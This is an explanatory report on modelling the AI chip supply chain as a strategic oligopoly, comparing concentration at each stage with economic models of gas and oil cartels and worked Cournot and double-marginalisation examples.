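# Modelling the AI Compute Supply Chain as a Strategic Oligopoly

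## The supply chain for AI chips and the idea of an oligopoly model

The AI compute supply chain is the sequence of companies that turns chip designs, silicon and chipmaking machinery into computing power, or "compute", for artificial intelligence. Most compute comes from accelerators, which are chips suited to the huge volume of simple arithmetic that AI needs. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). An accelerator passes through several companies before an AI developer can use it. Each step is a stage with its own sellers and buyers, and at several stages one to three companies make nearly all the sales.

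An oligopoly is a market with so few sellers that each one takes the others' choices into account. Economists have built detailed mathematical models of oligopolies in natural gas and crude oil, where a small group of exporters, many of them states, decides how much reaches the market. Similar models may suit AI chips, but how well depends on who sells what at each stage of the supply chain.

### One accelerator, from machine to model

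*Complexities and Dependencies in the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (Hillrichs and Wölfl, 2025) divides chip production into three stages: design, manufacturing, and assembly, testing and packaging. Different companies, often in different countries, now specialise in each stage. *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy* (Bown and Wang, 2024) traces this split to 1987, when Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) became the first foundry, a company that makes chips under contract for outside designers, with $100 million of help from Taiwan's government. Stronger international protection of patents and trade secrets from 1995 helped the model spread, since designers could share their plans with a foundry without losing them to its other customers. Nvidia, the leading designer of accelerators, relies on foundries to make its chips.

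To make the chip, the foundry uses light to print the design onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that EUV took several decades and billions of dollars to develop. A rival therefore could not appear quickly. The paper also reports a dissenting view that a foundry might make high-end chips without EUV, though significantly less efficiently.

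TSMC dominates the next stage, with 75 percent of foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026), against 6 percent for Samsung and 5 percent for China's SMIC. Those shares include older and simpler chips. For the most advanced logic chips, which perform calculations, Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that 92 percent of fabrication takes place in Taiwan. One new factory costs about $20 billion, according to Bown and Wang, and a newcomer would also have to gain manufacturing experience. They cite a study of memory chips between 1974 and 1992 in which the cost of each chip fell 20 percent every time a maker's cumulative output doubled.

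A fast processor is little use if data reaches it slowly, so accelerators carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit right beside the processor. Three companies make it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50 percent of the revenue, Samsung 33 and Micron 18, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). These shares change quickly, and a year earlier SK Hynix had 64 percent and Samsung 15. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reported for a Korean news site that the investment bank Bernstein estimates Samsung took the lead in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion of HBM sales against SK Hynix's $7.6 billion. The estimate comes from regional export statistics, so it is rougher than a company's accounts.

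Advanced packaging joins the processor and the memory into a finished accelerator. TSMC does about 90 percent of this work too, with a process called CoWoS, so an accelerator designer usually buys both fabrication and packaging from TSMC. The designer then sells the accelerator. Akimitsu gives the leading accelerator seller, in practice Nvidia, about 86 percent of the market. AMD and Broadcom compete with Nvidia for customers and for TSMC's factory space.

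Many AI developers rent their accelerators by the hour from cloud providers, which run data centres and sell access to them over the internet. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26 percent of the cloud infrastructure market, Microsoft 19 percent, Google 16 percent, and Oracle and Alibaba 4 percent each, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). The whole market was worth $168 billion that quarter, 55 percent more than a year before. These figures include ordinary business computing as well as AI, so they are only a proxy for who owns the accelerators.

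AI developers are at the end of the chain, but they are becoming harder to distinguish from cloud providers. SpaceX, which bought the developer xAI in 2026, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both entered Synergy's list of the top ten cloud providers that quarter, with shares of 3 and 2 percent. Google operates at three stages of the chain because it designs TPUs, rents them out, and trains its own models on them.

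### Putting the stages on one scale

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) measures market concentration in a single number, which makes stages with one seller and stages with a dozen easier to compare. It is the sum of the sellers' squared percentage shares. A market with a single seller scores 10,000, and one with many tiny sellers scores close to zero. At the end of 2025, SK Hynix had 57 percent of the HBM market, Samsung 22 and Micron 21, so the index was 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here about 2.4. The current US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, down from 2,500 in the 2010 version.

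Akimitsu's contribution is to measure each stage of the AI chain with this one index. The foundry and accelerator rows below are lower bounds, obtained by squaring the published shares.

| Stage | Leading seller | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML, 100% | 10,000 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, about 90% | 8,100 |
| Accelerators | Nvidia, about 86% | at least 7,400 |
| Foundries, all chips | TSMC, 75% | at least 5,700 |
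| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, 57% (end of 2025) | 4,174 |
| Chip design software | top three firms, 74% | 2,030 |
| Cloud infrastructure | top three firms, 63% | 1,410 |
| Use of AI models | top firm, 19% | about 1,150 |

Concentration is mild among the firms that provide AI to users and severe among hardware suppliers. Akimitsu concludes that competition authorities focus on AI models and clouds, while the most concentrated stages are largely controlled by foreign firms that a national merger review cannot reach. Governments use export restrictions and subsidies for those stages instead.

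Some rows of the table are more reliable than others. The figure for model use is based on traffic through OpenRouter, a single platform that passes users' requests to many different models, so it leaves out large companies that deal directly with a developer. The HBM and cloud figures are already out of date. Second-quarter shares for 2026 lower the HBM figure to about 3,900. The squared shares of the three largest cloud providers summed to 1,410 in the third quarter of 2025 and now sum to 1,293. Neither change alters the order of the rows.

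The definition of the market matters much more. TSMC's 75 percent is its share of revenue among foundries. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the market research firm IDC, expects TSMC to reach 44 percent in 2026 under a wider definition of the industry that includes companies manufacturing their own designs. Squaring these shares gives 5,625 and 1,936 for the same company in the same year. Akimitsu argues that the stages in the table follow the technology, because a buyer who needs an EUV machine or CoWoS packaging cannot use something else. This is convincing for those two products but less so for cloud services, where the figures combine AI computing with everything else.

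### Dear inputs and missing inputs

A seller with the whole market to itself might do two kinds of harm, charging too much or refusing to sell. Akimitsu argues that for many inputs the refusal is the greater danger, and the reason is arithmetic. Let *C* be the cost of making one unit of a product, *p* the price of some input and *x* the amount of that input each unit needs. The input's cost share is then

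θ = *p x* / *C*

and a 1 percent rise in *p* raises *C* by θ percent. Take an input that makes up a thousandth of the cost of a chip. If its price doubles, the chip costs a tenth of a percent more. If the input disappears, there is no chip.

Akimitsu uses the example of gallium, a metal for which China accounts for about 99 percent of raw production. China put gallium under export licensing in 2023 and banned its sale to the United States in 2024, and the price outside China rose sharply. Chipmakers can afford the higher price because gallium is a negligible part of a finished chip's cost, but they cannot work without the metal.

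The argument holds for minerals but not for the whole chain, because accelerators are a large cost for data centre builders. Akimitsu cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that servers make up 60 percent of the cost of owning a very large AI data centre. If servers became 50 percent more expensive, owning the data centre would cost 30 percent more, and some customers would buy less computing power. High accelerator prices therefore do real damage even without an embargo.

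When an input is a small share of buyers' costs, they will also put up with a steep price before they cut their orders. The owner of a cheap and irreplaceable input could therefore charge far more than it does, so a low price today is weak evidence that the seller has no power over it.

### From concentration to market power

The main objection to drawing conclusions from an HHI is that concentration does not measure market power, a seller's ability to raise the price by selling less. Akimitsu accepts this warning, which comes from the economist Carl Shapiro. A firm may have a large share because it is better at the job, and a large share gives little power over the price if newcomers can enter easily or if the buyer is powerful too. ASML has no rival, but it sells to very few companies, and TSMC does not have to accept whatever price ASML sets.

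A small example with invented numbers shows what is at stake. Suppose buyers of accelerators take *Q* units in total, and the price that clears the market is

*P* = 100 − *Q*

so that each extra unit on sale lowers the price by 1. Every seller can make another unit for 20. This is the marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. Ignore factories and research for now, and suppose nobody runs short of capacity.

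With many small sellers, whenever the price is above 20, some seller can gain by making more and undercutting the others. The price falls to 20, buyers take 80 units, and no seller earns anything above cost.

A monopolist earns more by limiting output. Selling *Q* units earns a profit of (100 − *Q* − 20) × *Q*, which is largest at *Q* = 40, where the price is 60 and the profit is 1,600. Selling a 41st unit would lower the price to 59 on all 41 units and raise revenue from 2,400 to 2,419, so the extra unit would bring in 19 but cost 20.

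Three sellers fall in between, and the usual way to work out where is the Cournot equilibrium. This is an outcome in which each seller's quantity is its most profitable one, given the quantities the others sell. Suppose a seller expects its two rivals to sell *R* units between them. Its own profit from *q* units is (80 − *R* − *q*) × *q*, which is largest when

*q* = (80 − *R*) / 2

All three face the same problem, so they choose the same *q*, and *R* is 2*q*. Solving gives *q* = 20. Together they sell 60 units at a price of 40, and each earns 400. No seller can gain by changing only its own output. If it sells 19 or 21 units while the others stay at 20, its profit falls to 399.

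| Market | Units sold | Price | Sellers' joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many competing sellers | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Three Cournot sellers | 60 | 40 | 1,200 |
| One monopolist | 40 | 60 | 1,600 |

Three equal sellers have an HHI of 3,333. In the Cournot case, when sellers offer an identical product, their average margin over marginal cost, as a fraction of the price, equals the HHI divided by 10,000 and then by the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises 1 percent. In the example, the elasticity at a price of 40 is two thirds, so the margin is one third divided by two thirds, or one half, which matches a price of 40 on a cost of 20. The margin depends as much on the elasticity as on the HHI. At HBM's current HHI of about 3,900, the formula gives a margin of 39 percent if the elasticity is 1 and about 20 percent if it is 2.

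The formula also depends on how the sellers behave. If the same three sellers, with the same shares and the same HHI, compete by cutting prices and each has enough capacity to serve everyone, the price falls to 20. If they agree to act as one, it rises to 60. An HHI of 3,333 is therefore compatible with the whole range from the competitive price to the monopoly price, which illustrates Shapiro's point.

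Agreements of that kind are hard to keep. If the three share the monopolist's 40 units, each sells about 13 and earns 533, but a seller that secretly doubled its output to about 27 would earn 711 until the others noticed. Memory makers have colluded anyway. Bown and Wang recount that Samsung, Hynix (now SK Hynix) and Infineon pleaded guilty in 2004 and 2005 to fixing the prices of memory chips. They paid criminal fines, and some of their executives went to prison. Samsung and SK Hynix now make most of the world's HBM. The convictions are old and concern ordinary memory, but they are a reason to check the assumption of Cournot behaviour against prices.

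### The comparison with gas and oil

Economists have done most of their work on models of this sort for oil and gas, which resemble AI chips in several ways. Both markets have few large sellers, though the members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, supply only 32 to 40 percent of the world's crude oil by the figures Akimitsu quotes, a smaller share than the makers of HBM hold in their market. Both need expensive capacity that takes a long time to build. In both, governments decide who may buy, as when the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China. Trade in the two is also of the same order of magnitude. Hillrichs and Wölfl put world trade in chips, chipmaking equipment and materials at $1.2 trillion in 2022, against $3.3 trillion for oil and gas exports.

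The comparison with oil has limits. Crude oil from one country can mostly replace crude from another. Ordinary memory chips are almost as interchangeable, and Bown and Wang note that some even trade on a spot market, as oil does. An accelerator, however, needs its processor, memory and packaging all at once, so a shortage of any one holds up the whole product. According to the market research firm TrendForce, SK Hynix lost ground in 2026 partly because its newest HBM took longer than expected to pass a customer's tests. Oil exporters don't have to wait for refineries to approve their crude in quite the same way.

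The question is whether models of gas and oil markets, which include marginal costs, capacity limits and export quotas, can also explain the price of accelerators, how many reach the market, and who gains or loses when a government blocks a sale.

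## How gas and oil market models work, and how well they have predicted

The World Gas Model applies the reasoning of the three-seller example to an entire industry. Researchers at the University of Maryland, the German Institute for Economic Research (DIW Berlin) and the Technical University of Dresden built it. *The World Gas Model* (Egging, Holz and Gabriel, 2009) describes a version that covers 98 percent of the world's gas production and consumption. *Cartelization in Gas Markets* (Gabriel, Rosendahl and colleagues, 2012) uses a version with 41 nodes, each a country or a group of countries. This version runs from 2005 to 2030 in five-year steps, with a peak and an off-peak season, and has about 45,000 variables. An ordinary computer of the time solved it in 50 minutes.

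### The players

Each producer in the model chooses how much gas to extract at the going price, within limits on its daily output and its total output over the whole period. It sells to a trader, in effect its own export department. The trader moves the gas by pipeline or ships it as liquefied natural gas (LNG), and sells it in whichever countries pay best. The trader can also store gas in one season and sell it in the other.

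Only traders may withhold supply to raise the price. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets how far each trader does so in each market. Wherever a trader sells, its most profitable quantity satisfies

*P* − δ *s q* = *c*

where *P* is the price, *q* is the trader's own sales, *s* is the amount by which one extra unit lowers the price, and *c* is the full cost of delivering one more unit. The product *s q* is the revenue a trader loses on the gas it was already selling. At δ = 1 it counts the whole loss and behaves as a Cournot seller. At δ = 0 it ignores the loss and behaves as a competitive one. In the three-seller example *s* is 1 and *c* is 20, so each seller supplies 80 / (3 + δ) units. The price is 40 when δ is 1, about 31 when δ is one half, and 20 when δ is 0. Nobody can observe δ directly, so the modellers have to choose it.

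Pipeline and storage operators in the World Gas Model sell capacity to the traders. They charge a regulated fee that covers their costs, plus a congestion fee when traders want more capacity than is available. Traders do not pay such congestion fees in reality, but in the model the fees allocate scarce capacity to the traders who gain most from it. The operators cannot withhold capacity to raise the fees. Consumers do not act strategically, and each country has a demand curve like *P* = 100 − *Q* for each season and year. In another model, GASTALE, which covers the European market, exporters have market power, and so do the companies that buy from them and resell.

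### Conditions that switch on and off

With perfect competition, a modeller can find the market outcome by maximising the total gain to buyers and sellers. Many older gas models do this with linear programming. Holz, von Hirschhausen and Kemfert (2007), in *A strategic model of European gas supply (GASMOD)*, object that this assumes away the oligopoly. Cournot sellers each maximise their own profit, so there is usually no single total to maximise. The World Gas Model therefore solves the conditions for every player's best choice simultaneously.

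Most of these conditions come in pairs. A trader's sales to a country cannot be negative, and neither can the shortfall between the trader's cost and what an extra unit would bring in. At least one of the two must be zero. Either the trader sells something and exactly breaks even on the last unit, or it sells nothing because even the first unit would not pay:

*q* ≥ 0,  *c* + δ *s q* − *P* ≥ 0,  *q* × (*c* + δ *s q* − *P*) = 0

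A pipeline with capacity *K* and congestion fee *f* has a similar pair. If there is room to spare, the fee is zero. If there is a fee, the pipeline is full:

*f* ≥ 0,  *K* − *q* ≥ 0,  *f* × (*K* − *q*) = 0

Mathematicians call such a pair a complementarity condition. The system also contains ordinary equations, for example that traders buy exactly as much as producers sell. Each of these has a price that adjusts until the equation holds. A system that combines complementarity conditions with equations is a mixed complementarity problem.

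Suppose that one of the three Cournot sellers depends on a pipeline that carries only 14 units. Without that limit, each seller would sell 20, so the pipeline is full. The other two respond by selling 22 each, which brings total sales to 58 and the price to 42. Selling one more unit would earn the third seller 42, minus the 14 it would lose from the lower price on its existing sales, and minus its cost of 20, so the congestion fee is 8. With a capacity of 25, each seller would sell 20 and the fee would be zero. A fourth seller with a cost of 45 would stay out in either case.

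For one pipeline, you can try both cases, full and not full, by hand. Ten pipelines have 1,024 combinations, and the World Gas Model has far more than ten limits, so an algorithm has to search for a combination in which every condition holds. Each player's problem is convex, meaning any local optimum is also a global one, so any solution is an equilibrium. Models of this type can have more than one equilibrium.

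### How the model adds capacity

Pipeline and storage operators also choose how much to build. An operator adds capacity as long as the congestion fees that one more unit will earn in later years, discounted to the present, exceed the cost of building it, up to a limit on how much it can add in one period. New capacity becomes available five years later.

In the example, suppose the 14-unit pipeline serves five later periods, each extra unit of capacity costs 20, and there is no discounting. The first extra unit is worth about 8 × 5 = 40, so the operator expands the pipeline. As capacity grows, the third seller ships more and the fee falls, reaching 4 at a capacity of 17. Another unit is then worth 4 × 5 = 20, which only just covers its cost, so the operator stops. The pipeline is still full, because removing the remaining congestion would cost more than it would earn.

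Two of the model's assumptions matter when applying it to chips. The model assumes that operators do not deliberately build slowly to keep fees high, which is reasonable for a regulated pipeline but much less so for a foundry such as TSMC. It also takes each producer's output capacity as an input, so it cannot predict a drilling boom that the modellers did not include.

The operators also know all future fees in advance. *Multi-Period Natural Gas Market Modeling* (Egging, 2010) relaxed this assumption in a smaller version of the model with 19 regions and 78,768 variables. Its investors face four possible futures, which differ in whether a gas cartel forms and how fast importing regions run down their own reserves. Investors who have to hedge between these futures build at noticeably different times and places than investors who know the future.

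### Simulating a gas cartel

The Gas Exporting Countries Forum, founded in Tehran in 2001, includes Russia, Iran and Qatar. In 2009 its members held 64 percent of the world's remaining gas reserves but produced only 34 percent of its gas. Importers worried that it would become a gas version of OPEC.

Egging-Bratseth, Holz and colleagues (2009), in *Representing GASPEC with the World Gas Model*, simulated closer cooperation among these exporters, and then a harsher case in which they held back production. Simulated prices in importing countries rose by up to 22 percent. In a sensitivity case, prices in Europe and North America were up to 87 percent higher. The working-paper version (2008) adds that producers outside the group raised output by only 10 percent in that case.

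The model at that stage could not represent a cartel properly, because companies that turn LNG back into gas had their own market power and a country's pipeline and LNG sales did not move together. Gabriel and colleagues gave all market power to the traders and let the cartel's members sell through a single trader that maximises their joint profit. They then tried three sizes of cartel. Prices in the table are for 2020, in dollars per million British thermal units (MMBtu).

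| Cartel | Europe | Asia-Pacific | North America | Members' joint profit, 2020 | Members' joint profit, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.39 | 5.64 | 6.76 | | |
| Forum members | 9.45 | 5.96 | 6.79 | +5% | −3% |
| Plus the Caspian region | 10.50 | 6.10 | 6.80 | +18% | +12% |
| Plus the rest of the Middle East | 11.11 | 6.34 | 6.80 | +43% | +32% |

The gains for the largest cartel are calculated from the dollar profits that Gabriel and colleagues list. Their text gives 35 and 34 percent instead, without explaining the difference. The gain is large with either set of figures. The Forum on its own gains almost nothing, and by 2030 its members would be better off without a cartel.

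The three-seller example shows how a cartel can earn less than its members did separately. If two of the three sellers merge, the market has two Cournot sellers, each selling about 27 units at a price of about 47 and earning 711. The merged pair's combined profit therefore falls from 800 to 711. The third seller's profit rises from 400 to 711, because the price goes up and it doesn't cut its own output. If it joins as well, the three together earn the monopoly profit of 1,600.

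Much the same happens in the gas simulations. When the Forum cuts exports, Caspian producers sell more and invest 20 percent more in pipelines by 2030, while profits in the Middle Eastern countries outside the cartel triple. Both groups earn far more as outsiders than as members. Inside the cartel, Russia and North Africa cut their exports by more than a third and lose money in 2020, while the profits of Qatar and Iran almost double. Russia would agree to this only if it received a share of the others' gains, and Gabriel and colleagues doubt that the small total gain would cover the cost of negotiating such payments.

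Europe suffers most because it depends on pipelines from the cartel's members. European consumers lose $63.8 billion in 2020 under the largest cartel. Asian buyers, who import mostly by ship, can switch suppliers more easily. Prices inside Russia fall because gas that is not exported stays in the domestic market.

The two studies disagree about North America. Egging-Bratseth and colleagues found it among the regions most affected, but in the later study the price there rises by only 3 or 4 cents. Forecasts of US shale gas had risen in the meantime, but the new way of representing the cartel is the more likely reason for the change, because a Forum cartel still had only a small effect on North America when Gabriel and colleagues put the older, lower forecast back into the model. A result that depends so much on how collusion is modelled should not carry much weight alone.

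### OPEC and its smaller rivals

Economists usually model oil as a market with one large seller, the cartel, and a "fringe" of small producers who take the price as given. With the basic demand, *P* = 100 − *Q*, and a cost of 20 per unit, the cartel would charge 60 if there were no fringe. The fringe's costs rise as it pumps more, so in this example it supplies one unit for every 1 by which the price exceeds 20. The outcome then depends on what the cartel expects the small producers to do.

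If the cartel takes the fringe's output as fixed, as in a Cournot model, each side sells about 27 units, the price is 47 and the cartel earns 711. If the cartel instead moves first, knowing that the fringe will produce more when the cartel cuts output, it cuts less. It then sells 40 units, the fringe sells 20, the price is 40 and the cartel earns 800. This is the dominant-firm model, a case of Stackelberg leadership.

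Oil is also harder to model because a barrel sold today cannot be sold later. A price-taking producer will spread its sales over time only if the price minus the extraction cost rises at the rate of interest. If it rose more slowly, the producer would earn more by selling now and investing the money. Salant added depletion to the cartel model in 1976. In his version, the cartel chooses a path of prices at the same time as the fringe of price-taking producers chooses a path of output. Later economists let the cartel move first.

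*When OPEC Leads and the Fringe Follows* (Benchekroun, Elgersma and colleagues, 2026) compares these versions using numbers for the world oil market and finds that leadership reliably helps the cartel only if it can commit to its announced prices. Without commitment, the cartel can earn less than if it had moved at the same time as everyone else. In the simultaneous game it can even earn less than under perfect competition, a possibility that Ulph and Folie pointed out in 1978. Depletion has little to do with chips, which do not run out, but the commitment problem applies to any seller or government that announces a long-term plan.

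The evidence that OPEC has market power is stronger than the evidence that its members act as a single cartel, as these models assume. Golombek, Irarrazabal and Ma (2015), in *OPEC's market power*, estimated a dominant-firm model on quarterly data from 1986 to 2009 and found that OPEC exercised market power. But their model treats OPEC as a single seller, so it cannot show that its members act as one. De Cannière (2025), in *Pump it?*, estimates a cartel-and-fringe model using much more detailed data on production, costs and reserves, but it has the same limitation.

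Huppmann and Holz (2012), in *Crude Oil Market Power*, simulated the market under several assumptions about how suppliers behave and compared the results with reported prices and quantities. Before 2008, the best match was a simulation in which Saudi Arabia led, the other OPEC members each acted for themselves, and a fringe followed. In 2008 and 2009, the data moved closer to perfect competition.

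Huppmann later attributed this to changes in the fringe's spare capacity. When the fringe has little, it cannot replace the oil that a leader withholds, so the leader's market power grows. When demand collapses in a recession, the fringe has more spare capacity and the leader's power shrinks. A two-stage model built on this idea follows oil prices from 2003 to 2011 better than an ordinary Cournot model with a fringe. It also suggests that a seller's market power can change within months while its market share hardly moves. This matters for accelerators because their makers all compete for the same packaging capacity.

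### Cournot or competition?

Holz and colleagues simulated the European gas market of 2003 under three market structures and judged Cournot behaviour by both exporters and wholesalers the most accurate. *Supply disruptions and regional price effects in a spatial oligopoly* (Growitsch, Hecking and Panke, 2013) tested a global gas model against the results for 2010. Under perfect competition, simulated prices were too low in almost every country compared, and simulated demand was 9.7 percent too high in Europe and 3.7 percent too high in Asia and Oceania. The fit improved when the model treated eleven large exporters as Cournot sellers and everyone else as price takers. The exception was the United States, which perfect competition described well.

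The Cournot model has a real advantage, but perhaps a smaller one than it seems. Growitsch and colleagues also varied how strongly buyers respond to price. Simulated prices were well above actual prices when demand was 50 percent less elastic, and too low almost everywhere when it was 50 percent more elastic. They kept the elasticities that gave the best fit, apparently in the Cournot model, which favours that model in a comparison with the competitive one. Prices can be high because sellers withhold supply or because buyers cannot do without the product, and a single year of data does not separate these causes very well.

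### Missing the shale boom

Few modellers check their old forecasts against what happened. Seeliger (2023), in *Modelling Natural Gas Markets*, did so for the 2020 forecasts of MAGELAN, a global gas model he developed in 2005. MAGELAN assumes perfect competition and takes demand as given. All figures are in billion cubic metres (bcm) per year.

| | Forecast for 2020 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| World gas production | 3,981 | 3,994 |
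| US production | 513 | 948 |
| Russian production | 829 | 693 |
| Australian production | 65 | 154 |
| US imports of LNG | 120 | 2 |
| World LNG imports | 464 | 479 |

The forecast of the world total is nearly perfect, but Seeliger attributes this to the demand forecasts he averaged from other sources, not to the model. The forecasts for single countries are much worse. The United States produced almost twice as much as forecast because of shale gas, and became an exporter. China's output, which Seeliger set at 60 bcm as an input to the model, reached 205 bcm.

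MAGELAN overestimated gas production in Russia, Qatar and Algeria. With world demand fixed in advance, the 435 bcm of American gas it did not foresee has to displace gas from other producers. These overestimates could therefore be due to shale rather than to exporters withholding gas, which a competitive model would miss.

A Cournot model would not have helped, because the mistake was in the inputs. The World Gas Model includes market power and had newer data, but its standard case still put US production in 2020 at 545 bcm, about 400 bcm below the actual figure, though the two sources count output slightly differently. Gabriel and colleagues had calibrated the model to the US government's 2009 forecast. The only other shale assumption they tested was lower, with unconventional gas output 7 to 23 percent below the standard case. However, they presented the standard case as a baseline for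 comparing cartels and said it was not a forecast.

### Russia's cuts

Models with strategic sellers should have done better with Russia, and in some ways they did. Russia had already shut off gas to Ukraine in 2006 and 2009, and Gabriel and colleagues cited those episodes as a reason to model market power. Europe had the largest price rise in all their cartel simulations. But Egging, Holz and Gabriel expected Europe to keep relying on pipeline gas and the rush for LNG to fade before 2030. The LNG forecast was already wrong by 2021, when LNG trade reached a record of more than 500 bcm.

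None of these simulations prepared readers for the scale of the gas crisis that followed. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA), the European benchmark price rose from less than $10 per MMBtu in the first half of 2021 to more than $30 in December. Lower Russian exports contributed, as did bad weather, LNG outages and a lack of new projects. The IEA describes Russia's behaviour after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 as "strategic withholding". There were warnings. *Detecting Structural breakpoints in natural gas and electricity wholesale prices* (2024) recounts that Russia had let less gas flow into the storage sites it controlled, and that in December 2021 the Ukrainian company Naftogaz complained to the European Commission about the market power of Gazprom, Russia's state exporter.

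In the 2012 study's simulation of a Forum cartel, Russia cuts its exports by more than a third, and the European price rises by 13 percent. A model with five-year steps would understate the price spike from a crisis that lasts for months, because it averages the crisis over the whole step. The assumption that sellers seek profit is a more serious problem. Russia loses money in that simulation, so under this assumption it would have no reason to make such a cut alone. Seeliger's model, MAGELAN, includes a political limit on the buyer's side, under which no supplier may provide more than 40 percent of Germany's gas imports. The limit seemed a reasonable precaution, but Russia's real share passed 55 percent.

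### A blockade, simulated and real

A sharper test came in 2026, when Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which Qatar ships its LNG. Growitsch and colleagues had simulated a six-month closure thirteen years earlier. In their simulation, the price in Japan rose by $171 per thousand cubic metres (about $5 per MMBtu), from a base of $505, and the price in Britain rose by up to $79 (about $2 per MMBtu). Japan was more exposed because it buys all its imports on the LNG market, while Britain also imports gas by pipeline and produces some of its own.

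Asia and Europe did both pay more for gas in 2026. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that prices had spiked but stayed well below their 2022 levels, partly because buyers in both regions adjusted. The S&P Global benchmark for LNG delivered to Northeast Asia rose by about $8, from $10.70 on 27 February to $18.92 on 13 March. The European benchmark averaged $17.30 from March to August, about $5, or more than 40 percent, above the year before, according to the Italian energy publication RiEnergia.

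The simulation got the direction right, and probably the order of the regions, but the real increases were about twice as large. The comparison is rough, because the simulated prices for Japan include gas under long-term contracts, while the Asian benchmark covers only spot cargoes. Still, prices rose more even though the real closure removed a smaller share of the world's LNG, almost 20 percent, compared with the 29 percent of LNG trade that Gulf exports had made up in 2010. Growitsch and colleagues had named one possible cause. Everyone in their model, including the companies that decide when to empty their gas storage, knows in advance how long the closure will last, which nobody knew in March 2026.

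## Modelling prices and profits when several stages have market power

So far the sellers in the running example have sold straight to users, but in the AI chip supply chain sellers at more than one stage can raise the price. Double marginalisation is the extra price rise when sellers at successive stages each add a margin. European gas had the same structure in the 1990s, when a few producers sold to national gas companies, most of them monopolies at home, which resold the gas to households, factories and power stations. *GASTALE* (Boots, Rijkers and Hobbs, 2003) was the first energy model with an oligopoly at both levels.

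### Why each margin makes the next demand curve steeper

GASTALE's traders buy gas at a border price that they take as given and compete as Cournot sellers for final customers. The producers also compete by choosing quantities, but they anticipate how the traders will react, which makes them Stackelberg leaders, like the oil cartel that moves before its fringe.

Suppose users' demand is *P* = *a* − *bQ* and a trader pays *w* for each unit. Like any Cournot seller, a trader with sales of *y* units stops where the price, less the revenue that an extra unit would cost it on its other sales, equals what it pays:

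*P* − *by* = *w*

With *R* identical traders, each sells *Q*/*R*. Putting this and the demand curve into the condition gives

*w* = *a* − *b* × (*R* + 1)/*R* × *Q*

This is the price at which the traders will buy *Q* units, so it is the demand curve that the producers face. It starts at the same height as the users' curve and falls faster. With one trader it is twice as steep, and with nine it is only a ninth steeper. Competitive traders do not change the slope. Any cost of their own, such as a pipeline tariff, lowers the whole curve by that amount.

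When the demand curve is steeper, an extra unit lowers the price more, so producers restrict output more. The same step works for any number of stages. If a stage has *n* equal Cournot sellers, the demand curve facing the stage above them is (*n* + 1)/*n* times as steep as the one they face.

### A designer, three clouds and a foundry

In the running example, one designer sells chips to three clouds, which rent them out to users with demand *P* = 100 − *Q*. Each chip costs the designer 20, and the clouds' only cost is the chip price *w*. With three clouds, the designer faces the demand curve *w* = 100 − (4/3)*Q*. Its profit is highest at 30 units, where the chip price is 60 and the final price is 70. The designer earns 1,200 and each cloud earns 100.

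The next case adds a monopoly foundry that sets its price first. The foundry bears the cost of 20, and the designer's only cost is what it pays the foundry. A single designer doubles the slope of demand again, so the foundry can charge 100 − (8/3)*Q* for *Q* units and maximizes its profit by selling 15 units at 60. The designer resells them at 80 and the clouds at 85.

| Sellers | Units | Final price | Foundry's profit | Designer's profit | Clouds' joint profit | Total profit |
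|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer and three clouds | 30 | 70 | | 1,200 | 300 | 1,500 |
| Foundry, designer and three clouds | 15 | 85 | 600 | 300 | 75 | 975 |
| One integrated firm | 40 | 60 | | | | 1,600 |

The integrated firm is a monopolist, yet it charges users less than the chain does and earns more than all the firms in the chain combined. This is because each firm in the chain sets its margin without considering the sales the other firms lose as a result. Boots and colleagues cite the economist Jean Tirole's remark that a chain of monopolies is worse than a monopoly.

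Total output is the competitive 80 units multiplied by *n*/(*n* + 1) for each stage, here 80 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 3/4 = 15. A monopoly machine maker above the foundry would halve output again. The order in which firms move doesn't change total output, but it affects how the profit is divided. If the designer set its margin before the foundry set its price, the designer would earn 600 and the foundry 300, and users would still pay 85.

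### What GASTALE found

Boots and colleagues applied the model to eight countries, each with three types of customer, using demand curves that pass through the actual prices and quantities of 1995. Thirteen producers supply these countries. Each country has one trader, except Germany, which has two. The table gives money in billions of dollars. Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid.

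| | Competition at both levels | Only producers have market power | Producers and traders have market power | As before, with nine traders in every country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas produced (bcm) | 377 | 327 | 213 | 305 |
| Producers' profit | 14.1 | 19.1 | 10.4 | 17.1 |
| Traders' profit | 0 | 0 | 18.5 | 5.7 |
| Consumer surplus | 37.4 | 30.3 | 12.1 | 25.8 |
| Total | 51.4 | 49.3 | 41.0 | 48.5 |

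Market power among producers alone raises final prices by 3 to 36 percent over the competitive level. Adding traders' market power brings the increase to 7 to 89 percent and makes the loss to society about five times as large. The ranking stays the same when Boots and colleagues make demand 50 percent less elastic, though the amounts change a great deal.

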